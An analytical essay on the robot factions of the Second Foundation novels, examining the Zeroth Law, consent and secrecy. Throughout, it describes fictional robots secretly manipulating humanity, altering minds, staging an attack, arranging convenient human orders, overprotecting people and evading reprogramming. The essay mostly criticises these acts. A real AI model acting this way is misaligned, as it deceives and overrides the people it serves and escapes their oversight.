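The Fandom wiki describes wars that lasted thousands of years and had no clear end. Its chronology draws on a timeline in *Foundation's Triumph*, but a fan wiki is a weak authority for details. According to the wiki, the Calvinians later worked through human allies. About three thousand years into the imperial calendar, they supported Shoree-Harn, who tried and failed to introduce a new calendar and loosen a rigid society. Some nine thousand years later, in the year *Foundation's Fear* takes place, a group led by the robot R. Plussix moved to Trantor.

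The Calvinians' beliefs put them at a disadvantage in the fight. A Giskardian may deceive officials, alter minds and endanger bystanders if it thinks that humanity will benefit. A Calvinian has to stop fighting to save a bystander, and anyone who discovers what it is can order it to reveal where its friends are hiding. Daneel also had Giskard's mental powers and, for long periods, high office in the Empire, and his side could hope to convert the Calvinians it captured. The Giskardians had fewer scruples about individual people, so they could be expected to win whether or not they were right.

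The losers survived by hiding. In *Fundación y caos*, the Spanish edition of his novel, Bear gives a bleak picture of what hiding can do to a robot. Farad Sinter's hunters catch a robot shaped like a woman, who has lived in the dark corners of Trantor for thousands of years. Strips of artificial flesh hang from her arms, and she speaks a dialect that only scholars still know. She tells Sinter that she is the last, that she is abandoned and that she no longer works properly. Bear doesn't say which side she fought on, if any.

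Plussix's group is in better condition. It operates from an old warehouse and keeps the head of the robot Giskard in a chamber below. Although the Calvinians reject Giskard's law, they have preserved his memories, which show how it began.

### Plussix's plot against psychohistory

In *Foundation and Chaos*, the Calvinians want to remove psychohistory from Seldon's mind, presumably because they believe people should run their own lives. On that view, a science that lets a few planners secretly steer whole populations is about the worst thing Daneel could acquire. The First Law rules out killing Seldon, and few robots outside Daneel's circle have the mentalic powers needed to alter his mind by force, so the group recruits human mentalics.

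Its most gifted recruit is Klia Asgar, a courier in the underworld of Dahl, one of Trantor's poorer sectors. The Asimov Reviews page on *Foundation and Chaos* recounts that while she is on the run from Sinter's men, a mysterious man in green approaches her, claims to have the same powers and offers her a new life among his "brothers and sisters". Seldon's granddaughter Wanda is also looking for her, on behalf of the future Second Foundation. Klia wants to be left alone, and at first she sees the party of human freedom as another group pursuing her.

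Klia reaches the warehouse and falls in love with Brann, another mentalic. By then they know that their hosts are robots. Brann has already thought of the idea when Klia tells him that together they could be invincible and could "persuade" the robots, meaning change their minds by mental force.

Meanwhile, the truth about the robots gets out another way. Linge Chen, the head of the Commission of Public Safety and the real ruler of the Empire, has sent an agent named Mors Planch to find the missing Lodovik Trema. On the planet Madder Loss, Planch secretly records Lodovik talking with Daneel. He is horrified to learn from their conversation that immortal beings have been manipulating the Empire. But he can't think of anyone to tell, because recordings are easy to fake, his reputation is poor, and the conversation sounds to him like the ravings of a secret text from Mycogen, a closed community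 on Trantor that preserves a dead robot.

Sinter has no such doubts. He has Planch brought back to Trantor, shows the young Emperor the recording and the captured robot, and uses both to promote his own commission over Chen's. He says he is saving humanity from servitude to machines, and he also expects to become the most powerful man among the Commission's rival barons. Chen has foreseen all this. While his servant dresses him for the meeting, he explains that he will pretend to be beaten.

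The episode is a small trial of the Calvinian policy, and it goes badly because the first politician to learn the truth uses it in a struggle for power. A Calvinian could answer that Sinter profits because hardly anyone else knows, and that no one would have this advantage if everyone were told. Planch's difficulty is harder to answer, because after so many centuries of suppression the true history of the galaxy sounds insane. A robot who wanted people to believe it would probably have to show itself as proof.

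The plot against Seldon fails. In the closing crisis, Dors slightly weakens a mental attack by Vara Liso, the mentalic who hunts on Sinter's behalf. Seldon then renounces psychohistory, though the Calvinians have not taken it from him. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* explains that he realises a tyrannical mentalic could defeat his plan. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, since he had created the Second Foundation to deal with such surprises. He is back at work on the plan by the start of Brin's novel.

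Vara Liso supports the Calvinian argument better than anything Plussix does. The blurb of the Spanish edition credits Bear with the idea that she is humanity's immune reaction to Daneel's guidance. On this view, humans were already resisting the robots without knowing they existed, although the person through whom they resisted was as dangerous to other people as to any robot.

Brin writes that after the plot, Lodovik hijacked the captured Calvinians on their way to be converted. They now seem to work for him, and one of them pilots Dors's ship. Klia and Brann, whom the Calvinians recruited against Daneel, are now in his care on Smushell.

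### Manipulating people in order to free them

Plussix's group objects to robots changing people's minds and hiding the truth from them, yet it plans to change Seldon's mind and hides the truth even from its own members. In Bear's novel, Lodovik finds himself speaking of a vast fire that served humanity but not justice, apparently the robots' destruction of alien life. Kallusin, one of Plussix's followers, asks Lodovik whether he knows about these events, because Plussix has never told Kallusin about them.

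Plussix's Calvinians may have done worse earlier. According to Fandom, they found the simulated Voltaire and Joan of Arc and helped start the renaissance on Sark. If so, they share the blame for the disasters that followed there and on Trantor, and they risked other people's lives, which the First Law should have made very hard for them.

One defence of the Calvinians is that Daneel had tampered with Seldon first. While talking with Wanda, Seldon wonders how easily someone could use him for larger political ends. She asks whom he means and suggests names, but he cannot go on, however hard he tries. Later Daneel comes to his apartment with two other robots. Seldon feels a wave of calm before he sees them, and Daneel tells him that he will not remember. Seldon was never free to make up his own mind about Daneel, so the Calvinians would not be taking that freedom away.

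This would justify removing the restraints on Seldon's memory and speech, but not removing psychohistory, which he has spent his life creating and regards as his own. A robot that believed in telling people the truth would explain to him who had been guiding him and then let him choose, even if he chose to go on helping Daneel, but Plussix's plan doesn't include this.

The Calvinians could also plead that they are fighting a war and that Daneel would quickly destroy any robot who acted openly. But the Third Law ranks self-preservation last, so their own survival cannot excuse wronging a human being. They would have to argue that people need the Calvinians to survive. They would then be deciding what is good for people in the long run without asking them, which is much like Daneel's own reasoning.

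The Calvinians still differ from Daneel in proposing to interfere with one man, whereas he interferes with everyone, and their stated aim would end the secrecy. They have also gathered human mentalics who might be able to overpower them. Plussix probably couldn't stop Klia and Brann if they turned on the robots in the warehouse, so the Calvinians have taken some risk for their belief that humans should be in charge. Daneel's allies recruit mentalics too, but he has his own powers to counter theirs.

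### What the First Law still permits

More careful Calvinians would avoid Plussix's hypocrisy, but they would still have a problem with the Three Laws themselves. The Calvinians speak as if obedience came first, but it comes second in the laws they revere. It counts only once the First Law, as Brin puts it on his blog, "is fully satisfied".

Asimov explored the consequences in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Scientists at a space station have to expose themselves briefly to radiation, which is safe if they leave in time. The robots, which have no Zeroth Law, keep rushing in to pull them out. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* makes the general point that nobody can order a robot not to interrupt an experiment that involves an acceptable risk, because obedience is subordinate to protection. It makes no difference that the scientists understand the danger and have consented to it.

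That year, Jack Williamson published a darker version of the same idea, "With Folded Hands", in which machines directed to serve, obey and guard people from harm take over a town. They forbid driving, sport and sharp tools, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* calls the universe of the Foundation sequels a slightly nicer version of this story, because its robots do not micromanage. A Giskardian could claim some credit for that, because a robot with only the Three Laws must step in whenever it sees a person in danger, while Daneel has reason to consider what constant protection does to humanity as a whole, and therefore to hold back.

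Solaria, the planet Brin had in mind as the Calvinians' home, reflects badly on their principles. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, twenty thousand people live there, each with some ten thousand obedient robots. They live alone on huge estates and can hardly bear to be in a room together. In *Robots and Empire*, the Solarians have also taught their robots that only people with a Solarian accent are human, which leaves the robots free to attack everyone else. So even perfect obedience depends on whose orders count, and those people may use their orders against others.

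The Three Laws could even produce something like Daneel's Empire. Chaos on Santanni killed particular people, including Seldon's son, and a Calvinian that foreseen the riots would have had to prevent them. If it knew a new invention would cause them, it would have had to suppress the invention, even if the inventor ordered it not to. Robots who did this on every planet would create a dull, safe society without ever invoking humanity as a whole. Carey makes a similar point in a review for NESFA, blaming the Three Laws as well as the Zeroth for Daneel's inability to tell the safest path from the best one.

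Rejecting the Zeroth Law greatly changes the means a robot may use. A Calvinian at Three Mile Island would have had to save the people of Earth from Mandamus, even if it expected their descendants to benefit from losing the planet. The Three Laws forbid a robot to sacrifice people for an abstraction, but they allow it to overprotect them.

The Calvinians could try to limit that care by counting lost freedom as an injury. A robot would then weigh the harm of dragging a scientist out of the laboratory against the harm of the radiation. This would help in many cases, but the robot would still make the decision, and the scientist's opinion would be one factor in it.

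A robot's ignorance of the future is a better safeguard of obedience, because the First Law can require a robot to prevent only the harm that it foresees. An ordinary robot foresees a fall down the stairs more easily than a riot in thirty years' time. With psychohistory, a robot could trace distant deaths back to small decisions, and would find a First Law reason to overrule almost any order. This gives Plussix's plot a better rationale than hostility to Daneel, because without psychohistory even robots who keep strictly to the Three Laws have more room to obey people.

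The direct remedy would be to change the First Law. The managers in "Little Lost Robot" have already tried this by ordering a few robots built without the inaction clause. Susan Calvin is appalled and points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Roger MacBride Allen developed a fuller revision in a trilogy set on the planet Inferno, where a human roboticist, Fredda Leving, builds robots under New Laws. These robots may not injure people but have no duty to prevent every injury, and they cooperate with people instead of obeying them. Fandom reports that the robot wars later reached Inferno, where the New Law robots were destroyed or went into hiding.

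The Calvinians deny that any robot has the right to write such laws, so they would need a human to do it, and the Empire has no roboticists. Before a human could change their laws, the Calvinians would have to tell people that robots exist.

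## Robots and humans who reject both sides

The robot Lodovik Trema was among Daneel's best agents. He laid some of the groundwork for the Foundation on Terminus, and Daneel was training him as a possible successor, as he now trains Zun Lurrin. Then an accident frees Lodovik from the compulsion to obey the Laws of Robotics, on which both factions rely. He still behaves fairly well without it, and by the end of Brin's novel he has allies, including some who are only partly robots.

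### The accident and the voice of Voltaire

A neutrino storm from an exploding star strikes Lodovik's ship, killing every human aboard and stunning him. Under Seldon's deal with the software minds on Trantor, copies of the simulated Voltaire and Joan of Arc had been sent out of the galaxy on the shock waves of such stars. One copy of Voltaire is traveling on this wave, and part of it lodges in Lodovik's brain and stays there as a voice that comments on what he does.

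The historical Voltaire, an eighteenth-century French writer, spent much of his life attacking the authority of the Church. The simulation takes a similar view of the laws of robotics and tells Lodovik that it has freed him from chains. Lodovik is not grateful, and tries to explain that robots love those chains because the laws direct their every desire towards serving people.

According to the publisher's description of *Foundation and Chaos*, Daneel has Lodovik secretly reprogrammed to ensure his loyalty, much as he adjusts people who worry him. The reprogramming doesn't last, and in Brin's novel Lodovik is still free of the laws. Dors can't understand why Daneel trusted him with the captured Calvinians, whom Lodovik then hijacked. She suspects that Daneel doesn't know how to treat a robot who chooses to act ethically.

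Zun worries that Dors may have caught a "Voltaire virus." If he is right about the virus, Lodovik has traded one outside control for another. But Lodovik argues with Voltaire's voice and often overrules it. When it says that nearly all the great monsters it knew thought they were sincere, he silences it and goes on respecting Daneel's sincerity. Like Seldon, who can't be certain which of his opinions came from Daneel, Lodovik still can't be certain which of his came from Voltaire.

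### What Lodovik wants when nothing compels him

Lodovik says he still wants to follow a softened version of the Zeroth Law. He cares about humanity's welfare, but the wish now feels "almost philosophical", and he no longer has to justify everything he does by that law. He poses as a journalist to interview scholars and artists. He also listens to students arguing in bars and to couples planning their lives on park benches, and sometimes he helps someone.

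Lodovik's disagreement with Daneel is narrower than Dors supposes. He admired Seldon's early work as a collaboration that drew on some of the best human minds in a thousand years. Then Daneel moved half the robots who were helping Seldon to a secret project involving human mentalics. Lodovik wants to understand this project before he tries to stop it. He doubts that Daneel should design the next phase of human existence, "at least not all by himself", an objection that would apply even to a wise and honest planner.

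Some of his suspicions prove correct. When he meets Dors on Panucopia, he suggests that Daneel staged the attempt to kill her and Seldon there forty years earlier. The hunters had nerve gas and smart bullets, yet they failed to kill two unarmed chimpanzees. Dors finds the idea incredible, but Daneel later tells Zun that he staged the attack to see how Seldon's mind worked under stress before letting him become First Minister. Daneel also admits that he was studying chimpanzees because he once considered breeding a new version of humanity that robots could serve more easily, an idea he now regrets.

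Lodovik makes a more alarming proposal, to let the chaos worlds run their course. Millions of people would die, but he points out that millions die anyway, after duller lives, and that many survivors of a renaissance say it was worth it. He suggests that if robots tried to calm these outbreaks instead of crushing them, perhaps one world in a thousand would come through to something better. His Calvinian escort replies that nobody can confine the experiment to one planet, because people leave and spread the madness. Lodovik would accept the gamble only if the worlds were truly isolated, and she suspects that he raised it for its shock value. No robot strictly bound by the First Law could recommend such a gamble, but a Giskardian could, and Giskard took a comparable one with Earth.

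### Why a decent robot alarms both factions

At their meeting on Panucopia, Dors listens to Lodovik, then draws a blaster from a slot in her arm and melts him to slag, though the First Law makes it hard for her to fire because he looks so human. Lodovik had expected this and sent a copy in his place. Speaking through a crude machine, he points out that she has just said "kill" when she could have said "deactivate".

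Dors has killed human beings twice for the sake of the Zeroth Law, while Lodovik has killed nobody. She later makes the comparison herself, noting that she has called him a dangerous deviant but that she too can override her deepest programming "if the rationalization is good enough".

The Calvinians are no friendlier at first. Lodovik walks into an obvious trap on the planet Glixon, hoping to find allies. Two robots guard him, one disguised as an elderly cleric and the other as a stout matron. When he tells them that he has harmed no person, the matron calls this "immaterial" because he is now capable of doing so. She says the First Law obliges them to remove the threat, and that even a Giskardian has to find an excuse before hurting somebody.

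Her argument has some force. A law that makes harm impossible protects people in advance, whereas a good record cannot guarantee the next decision. Lodovik's record without the laws is also short. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* complains that in Bear's novel he never uses his new freedom "to do something really menacing". This is a criticism of the plot, but it also weakens Lodovik as evidence, because if he has faced no great temptation, we know little about how he would resist one. His kindness may also be a habit from his years under the laws, which a robot built without them might never acquire.

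Lodovik replies that the laws no longer provide the protection his guards claim. He says the strictest Calvinians destroyed themselves long ago because they could not bear choices in which some people would live and others die, and that every robot still working has learned to compromise. If he is right, robots in both factions already rely on their own judgement, and the laws mainly determine how they justify it to themselves.

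This is especially awkward for Daneel, whose rule is supposed to be safe for people because a robot can want only their good. Dors's killings show how little that constraint protects any particular person, and Lodovik suggests that a robot might wish people well without it. The Calvinians have a different worry, because they have hidden for millennia to preserve the Three Laws in their original form.

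### Calvinians who would also keep the secret

In 1996, Brin described the Calvinians as robots who want people to know their own past. The two guards on Glixon do not fit that description, because they agree with Daneel that restoring humanity's full memory would be disastrous. Lodovik accuses them of splitting hairs, since Daneel keeps people ignorant to protect humanity and the guards would do so to protect individuals.

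The guards answer that Daneel tolerates millions of needless deaths every day, because his Empire leaves people free to take terrible risks and even to kill one another. The guards would fill the galaxy with robots who cook, tend fires and do all the dangerous work. Daneel thinks such care would sap people's spirit. The guards dispute this, and they also ask how a robot can worry about what happens "eventually" while trillions of real people die. The Three Laws were always liable to lead to this kind of overprotection, but the guards regard it as the proper purpose of robots.

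Lodovik silently objects that the more robots there are, the greater the chance that some will mutate or start reproducing without control. Robots with descendants might come to care more about them than about people, and natural selection would then turn the robots into humanity's competitors. This is one reason Daneel keeps the number of robots as low as he can, and Lodovik still agrees with his old leader on this point.

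He asks whether all Calvinians share the guards' plan, and infers from their silence that not all do. Then he asks whether they ever long to obey a human who knows what they are and gives the order freely. Brin treats the second question as the robot equivalent of dirty talk, and the guards are too appalled to answer. The question exposes a difficulty for them, because the people they want to keep ignorant could never give such an order.

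### The cyborgs and the sect that would consult people

The Calvinian leaders spare Lodovik and give him two new escorts, both disguised as women. One explains that some of her group no longer consider him a robot. They want to know what he thinks his obligations are now that no law defines them, a much more open-minded question than the guards asked. He detects nothing from her on the microwave channels that robots use, which he attributes to excellent shielding.

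Later in the novel Lodovik joins a faction of cyborgs, who are part human and part machine. Dors also fights for them after she turns against Daneel, and Kirkus Reviews lists cyborgs among the problems Daneel faces. The laws of robotics are hard to apply to cyborgs because the laws all depend on a clear line between robots and the humans they serve, and it is unclear whether a cyborg should obey orders or give them.

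*Forward and Backward with the Foundation* describes a robotic sect with "the radical view that humans ought to be consulted about their own future". The essay calls this one of the more attractive proposals in the book, but does not say whether the sect and the cyborgs are the same group. A plausible guess is that they are, because such a sect would suit Dors, who complains that Daneel and Giskard never consulted humans. But the sect could also be a separate ally of the cyborgs.

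Consulting people would be a middle course. The robots would not have to obey every order, but they could no longer rely on their own idea of what people need. They would first have to admit that they exist, then find a way to ask the inhabitants of twenty-five million planets what they want.

The Empire once had an assembly that might have been used to consult the public. In Brin's novel, Seldon describes the Nation, a house of parliament with more than a hundred million members that met for about seven hundred years on Demarchia, a planet near Trantor. Each world elected between one and ten representatives. They served ten-year terms, working there in jobs such as shoemaking and cooking, and debated at night. Seldon says that the Nation made some dramatic mistakes but also passed some of the Empire's best laws. Its golden age ended when the first chaos plagues spread through the galaxy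 and brought back direct imperial rule. A Giskardian would blame the freedom of that period for the plagues, but the Nation shows that public consultation on this scale was possible.

### The rebels of Ktlina

The people of Ktlina, the latest chaos world, don't want robots or emperors to decide for them. The rebels who seize Seldon's ship first destroy a police vessel that was about to arrest him. Their chief speakers are Sybyl, a scientist who worked for Seldon on the simulated Joan and Voltaire forty years earlier, and Gornon Vlimt, an artist from the Eccentric Order. (The movement is not quite free of robots, since on the voyage home Vlimt turns out to be a Calvinian one.)

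They say people on Ktlina can discuss anything, change their profession or social class, and try an experiment without waiting half a lifetime for a committee to approve it. Sybyl uses Seldon's own treatment as an example. After he appears to have another stroke, her doctors put him in a coffin-shaped machine that leaves him looking five or ten years younger and able to walk across the room. She asks him to imagine a quadrillion old people who would like the same treatment.

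Seldon thanks Sybyl for the treatment but objects to the invention. He says that a doctor's mistake harms one patient, but there is only one civilization, and nobody knows what very long lives would do to its economies or to the chances of the young. Sybyl takes it on faith that human creativity will solve every such problem. But Seldon's caution would also do harm, because people would die without the treatment.

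The rebels blame sabotage for the ruin of every previous renaissance. In their account, imperial agents turn rival groups into fanatics, then ships drug the water, start fires and beam hatred into the cities. Horis Antic protests that many members of the quarantine service are themselves survivors of chaos who volunteered to help others, and Vlimt concedes that he has no proof yet. Lodovik, who used to be one of Daneel's agents, gives the charge some support when he speaks of those agents "interfering with and exacerbating" the outbreaks. But he is now Daneel's opponent, and he offers no details.

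Ktlina is better prepared than its predecessors. Survivors of earlier renaissances gathered there with the best inventions they had saved and built secret defences before the quarantine fleet arrived. They have shot down fourteen of the fleet's ships.

The rebels disagree about where freedom leads. Sybyl compares progress to the graph of a fixed number divided by *x* squared, which rises without limit as *x* approaches zero. If *x* is the time left before some date, a society is a hundred times higher on the curve one year before that date than ten years before it. She expects people to become practically immortal and all-powerful. Vlimt despises this obsession with power and knowledge. He wants art and ideas to develop in every direction until somebody finds a way to speak with God. Seldon notices that the two hopes are much alike, and that each rebel despises the other more with every detail.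 Such quarrels have helped to destroy earlier chaos worlds.

Daneel provides a more sober defence of the rebels' position when he tells Zun about the Maturity Principle, a belief of the age that invented robots. It held that children raised with the right mixture of trust and scepticism can judge any new idea on its merits, and that people who argue freely will correct one another's mistakes. Daneel says this worked for a while, then collapsed amid riots and despair, and he concludes that humanity is permanently flawed. Zun wonders whether the principle was sound until something new and insidious interfered with it. If so, the cure would be to remove the interference and let people grow up, which is closer to Ktlina's programme than to Daneel's.

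The rebels are much less convincing when they talk about everyone else. Sybyl plans to copy the ancient archives until every planet has thousands of copies. Seldon warns her that people in the distant past evidently tried the same thing and lost, but he does not ask whether the other planets want a renaissance. Sybyl has already told him that the whole Empire will share it "like it or not", so she would impose freedom on people much as Daneel imposes safety.

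Asimov Reviews found the robot factions so hard to tell apart that they recalled the rival Judean liberation fronts in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. The main differences, with some inference where a group's programme is vague, are these:

| Group | Laws it accepts | Who should decide | What it would tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskardians | Four Laws, with the Zeroth first | Daneel and his robots | Nothing about robots or the distant past |
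| Plussix's Calvinians | Three Laws | People, in principle | The truth, in principle |
| Calvinian guards on Glixon | Three Laws | Robots, wherever a life is at risk | Presumably that robots exist, but not humanity's full past |
| Lodovik Trema | None by compulsion; a softened Zeroth Law by choice | Not Daneel alone | Unsettled, though he challenges the secrecy |
| Cyborgs and the consulting sect (possibly one group) | Unclear | The sect wants people to have a say | For the sect, at least enough to let people answer |
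| Ktlina rebels | None; they are a human movement | Each person, though they would impose the renaissance on everyone | Everything, including the ancient archives |

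## Whether any human being agreed to the robots' rule

For most of the twenty thousand years in which robots have steered human affairs, people have not known enough to accept or refuse their help. Calvinians think this alone condemns the robots' rule. In *Foundation's Triumph*, Dors Venabili, the robot who guarded Seldon and became his wife, makes the same complaint from within Daneel's party. She has killed people for the sake of the Zeroth Law and still believes in it, but she leaves Daneel when she learns how he came to adopt it.

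### What Dors finds in Giskard's head

In Brin's novel, Lodovik draws Dors to Panucopia with a message that offers a truce "in the name of humanity" and promises a useful gift. She is certain the gift is a trap, but she cannot ask Daneel for instructions because she has to catch the next liner. On the way she talks to her simulated Joan of Arc, partly because she misses having a human to ask. During her marriage she could tell Seldon everything, and she remembers that consulting a human "felt natural and right."

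The gift is the head of R. Giskard Reventlov, which Plussix's Calvinians used to keep below their warehouse. Giskard's brain stopped working after he let Earth become radioactive, but according to Fandom, other robots can still read its memories. Dors learns from them that Giskard and Daneel went ahead with the Zeroth Law, as Brin puts it, "without consulting any humans at all."

Dors might have suspected a forgery, since the head has passed from one set of Daneel's opponents to another. But the memories match Asimov's *Robots and Empire*, in which the two robots develop the law in long conversations with each other. They travelled to Earth with Gladia, a woman from Solaria who had inherited them both, and could have asked her opinion of the new law at any point on the voyage.

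Elijah Baley's deathbed remark about the tapestry came closest to a human opinion on the Zeroth Law, but Baley was comforting a friend, not giving robots new powers. One human, Mandamus, did agree to the slow poisoning of Earth, which he had planned. Giskard then erased his memory of it, so he could not have told anyone.

According to Asimov Reviews, Dors defies Daneel's orders after reading the memories and races to find Seldon. Her disobedience breaks no law of robotics, because none of the Four Laws makes a robot obey another robot. Daneel's authority over his followers depends on their belief that he serves humanity properly, and Dors no longer believes it.

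### A correct law, wrongly adopted

Dors accepts the Zeroth Law's claim that humanity's good comes before any one person's. She objects that Daneel and Giskard changed the terms on which robots serve people and told nobody. If she had rejected the Zeroth Law, as Calvinians do, Daneel could have answered her by describing the dark age he hopes to shorten. That answer doesn't address her complaint, which would stand even if all his forecasts came true.

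Medical law separates the same two questions. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault. The patient's need for the operation is no defence. Cardozo allowed an exception only for an emergency in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon cannot wait.

The two complaints also have different remedies. Robots ought to give up a false law, but they could keep a correct one that they had adopted in the wrong way and start consulting people, which is roughly what one robotic sect proposes. Dors can therefore break with Daneel without accepting the Calvinian view that a robot may never put humanity first.

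Asking people might also have improved the robots' decisions. Carey points out that Seldon's Plan rests on mistaken assumptions about human nature, drawn from Daneel and Giskard's flawed analysis of incomplete facts, and that they never checked this analysis against what humans thought or wanted. Giskard, for example, feared that humanity would stagnate on Earth. Some people had already begun to leave, and he might have learned from a few conversations how many more would go if someone explained the danger to them.

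Dors asks for little, since a robot can consult people without obtaining their consent, and can ignore what they say. Gladia's approval would not have bound the rest of humanity either. But she might have objected or told other people, and the robots would at least have had to answer her.

### Why a robot would want an order

Giskardian robots would rather have a human order them to change the human condition, even though the Zeroth Law can justify their doing so on their own judgement. Brin explained this preference to the audience of Bear and colleagues in 1996, saying that the older laws still affect these robots "like an itch to be scratched."

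This follows from the ranking of the laws. A robot that overrides people for humanity's sake has a sufficient reason, but the Second Law still inclines it to obey them. If a human orders the same action, that conflict disappears, because the robot is also obeying someone. However, the First Law outranks the Second, so if the action hurts anybody, the robot still needs the Zeroth Law to justify it, whoever gave the order.

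The robots want an order largely for their own comfort. The Second Law requires them to obey human beings, but the human need not be well informed or have thought of the idea. A robot can decide what to do and then find someone who will order it to do so. Brin (2023), in *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox*, describes Daneel's robots as loyal but "relentlessly manipulative." On his account of the itch, they are manipulative partly because they are loyal, since a robot that cared nothing for human orders would have no reason to arrange them.

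### The boy who wanted people to be predictable

The first of the two examples Brin gave the panel was Seldon. The robots would shape his psychology until he was obsessed with predictability, then ask him to design a world in which equations could describe human society. He would think of psychohistory as his life's ambition, and the robots would have instructions from a human being to carry it out.

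Brin worked this idea into his novel three years later. One night the elderly Seldon can't sleep, and he remembers a teacher at his boarding school on Helicon. His childhood had been full of sudden shocks, and she was kind and steady. She taught him that people can be predictable, and that they will never surprise you if you understand what they need and want. She was dark, plump and matronly, while Dors was tall and sleek, yet for some reason the two merge in his memory. Brin strongly hints that the teacher was a robot, but doesn't say so in this scene. If she was, the robots comforted an unhappy boy in a way that would later make him useful to them.

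The robots went on managing Seldon after he grew up. Daneel gave him a wife, staged an attempt on his life and chose the nurse who pushes his wheelchair. Seldon knows some of this and is grateful for it. He believes he could never have created psychohistory without Dors's affection and Daneel's protection. But he also feels he has earned explanations from Daneel by "doing his bidding all these years," even though the Second Law should have made Daneel obey him.

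### The man who was always right

Brin's second example was Golan Trevize, the politician from Terminus who chooses Galaxia in Asimov's *Foundation's Edge* (1982). Gaia asks Trevize to choose because he is supposed to have a gift for deciding correctly, even when he lacks the facts to justify his decision. Joseph Miller, the pharmacologist who chaired the discussion of Bear and colleagues, was struck that the robots still needed a human being to make the final choice after preparing for fifteen thousand years. He compared Trevize to the observer in some versions of quantum mechanics, whose measurement determines which of several possible outcomes becomes real.

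Brin said that nobody could have such a gift and that Asimov knew it. In Brin's view, the robots raise Trevize to believe that he is always right, so that one day he will confidently order them to do what they have already decided to do. This is Brin's interpretation of another writer's character, though Miller found it plausible.

Even if nobody interfered with Trevize's upbringing, somebody chose the options he was given. He can choose a second Empire under the First Foundation, one under the Second Foundation, or Galaxia. When Miller suggested that the future had to be one of these three, Brin replied that the robots tell Trevize this, and that they could be expected to. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* observes that none of the futures seriously considered in Asimov's sequels does much for individual freedom, and that each has rulers who know better than everybody else. Trevize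 can't choose a future in which the robots reveal themselves and let people decide what to do next.

Trevize is uneasy about his choice. The same essay calls his position "weaselly" because he thinks Galaxia is the best solution but doesn't want to be part of it. According to TV Tropes, he describes himself as a "black box", since nobody can explain how he reaches his conclusions. He chose for everyone before he understood his own reasons, and he spends the next novel, *Foundation and Earth*, looking for them. He eventually concludes that humanity may need to unite against a threat from beyond the galaxy.

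### What such an order is worth

A Giskardian could object that other people shape every human being. If a mother brings up her daughter to love medicine and the daughter becomes a doctor, we still think the daughter chose her career. Seldon really loves mathematics, and it would be strange to say that his life's work isn't his own just because a good teacher encouraged him.

But the mother isn't raising her daughter to get a particular permission from her. Courts are suspicious of arrangements that look more like Daneel's. In English law, if a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, the court presumes that he used undue influence, and he has to show that she decided freely, usually by proving that she took independent advice. Seldon could hardly get any, because Daneel gave him most of what he knows about robots and the ancient past and keeps him from discussing it with other people.

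An order from a man whom Daneel has trained to agree with him is almost worthless as a check on the robots' judgement, because the man would probably give it even if Daneel's forecast were wrong. An independent human's agreement would give Daneel some reason for confidence when he is unsure of the forecast.

The order may still be some evidence of what Seldon wants, because people can outgrow their training. At the start of Brin's novel, Seldon avoids the neat palace gardens that most visitors prefer and sits by Shoufeen Woods, where the plants grow wild. He has fought chaos all his life, and now he feels drawn to it. He imagines the trees jeering at his Plan, and he has no good answer to some of their objections. In this mood, Seldon might well refuse the robots something, especially if he had heard the other side of the argument.

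### Permission to destroy the archives

Seldon soon has the opportunity. The rebels of Ktlina show him a fleet of ancient ships filled with records of the human past. Robots take over the yacht he is travelling on, and he gives them permission to destroy the ships and the records.

He has serious reasons for doing so. Sybyl means to copy the records to every planet, and he remembers the damage that followed when he revived Joan and Voltaire, and his son's death on Santanni. With these memories, he could decide on his own that the archives were too dangerous to keep.

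However, Seldon decides before he has the facts. When the novel begins, he is still waiting for Daneel to visit and answer his questions, and their last talk comes after the archives are destroyed. Carey says that Daneel has deceived Seldon, with the best of motives, about the facts on which his Plan depends. The Plan shapes Seldon's idea of what the archives would do to people. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* attributes several of Seldon's more shocking decisions in the novel to his trust in Daneel, and calls the destruction of the archives "appalling".

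The robots could also have asked someone else. Under the Second Law, Sybyl's order counts for as much as Seldon's, and she would have ordered them to save every record. If robots may pick which human to ask, they can usually get the answer they want. Seldon has no special authority over the archives either. He was First Minister of the Empire decades ago, but now he is a retired professor. If the records belong to anyone, they belong to all the descendants of the people who made them.

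The robots also probably could not have accepted a refusal. The Zeroth Law would require a robot who believed the records would spread chaos through the galaxy to destroy them, whatever Seldon said. In that case, his answer affected only how comfortable the robots felt. Destroying the records, which were the best evidence about the human past, would make it much harder for later generations to judge whether he had been right.

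### Gornon's scheme

On the voyage home, Gornon Vlimt, the artist among the rebels, turns out to be a Calvinian robot. He and his allies take Seldon to the city of Chica on Earth. This is the Chicago of Asimov's first novel, *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), in which a nuclear accident throws a retired tailor thousands of years into the future. The Calvinians want to send Seldon five hundred years ahead.

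Reviewers disagree about the reason. Asimov Reviews says Seldon would arrive when Daneel reveals his real plan for humanity, and would judge him. Kirkus Reviews says the robots want to safeguard the Seldon Plan.

The opening chapters of Brin's novel favour the first account. Seldon already expects Daneel's plan to replace his own. When he considers a problem more than five hundred years away, he reflects that his colleagues think the Plan will still be working then, but he doesn't. A traveller arriving at that time would be rather late to protect the Plan, but could still judge its replacement. The Calvinians are also unlikely guardians of psychohistory, having tried to wreck it the year before. Because these chapters come well before the scheme, they support this inference but don't prove it. Kirkus could also be partly right, because if Seldon ruled against Galaxia, the Foundation might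 survive to build its second Empire.

The scheme is a better way of getting a human decision than anything Daneel arranges. Seldon knows that robots exist and has heard from several sides of their quarrel. He would see what Daneel had made of humanity rather than rely on a forecast. People would also listen to him. By Trevize's time, according to *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, the Foundation's mayor wants more or less to establish "the church of Seldon."

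But the Calvinians have taken Seldon, their chosen judge, to Earth by force, and one of them has been lying to him about its own identity. Kirkus also counts Seldon's temporary rejuvenation as part of the plot. If so, the treatment that Sybyl offered him as proof of what free people can invent may also have prepared him for a journey that nobody had told him about. Like Daneel, the Calvinians want one eminent man to speak for quadrillions of people. Asimov Reviews says that the robot factions pursue Seldon because he has enough prestige to settle their differences or topple their enemies. This suggests that they expect him to rule in their favour.

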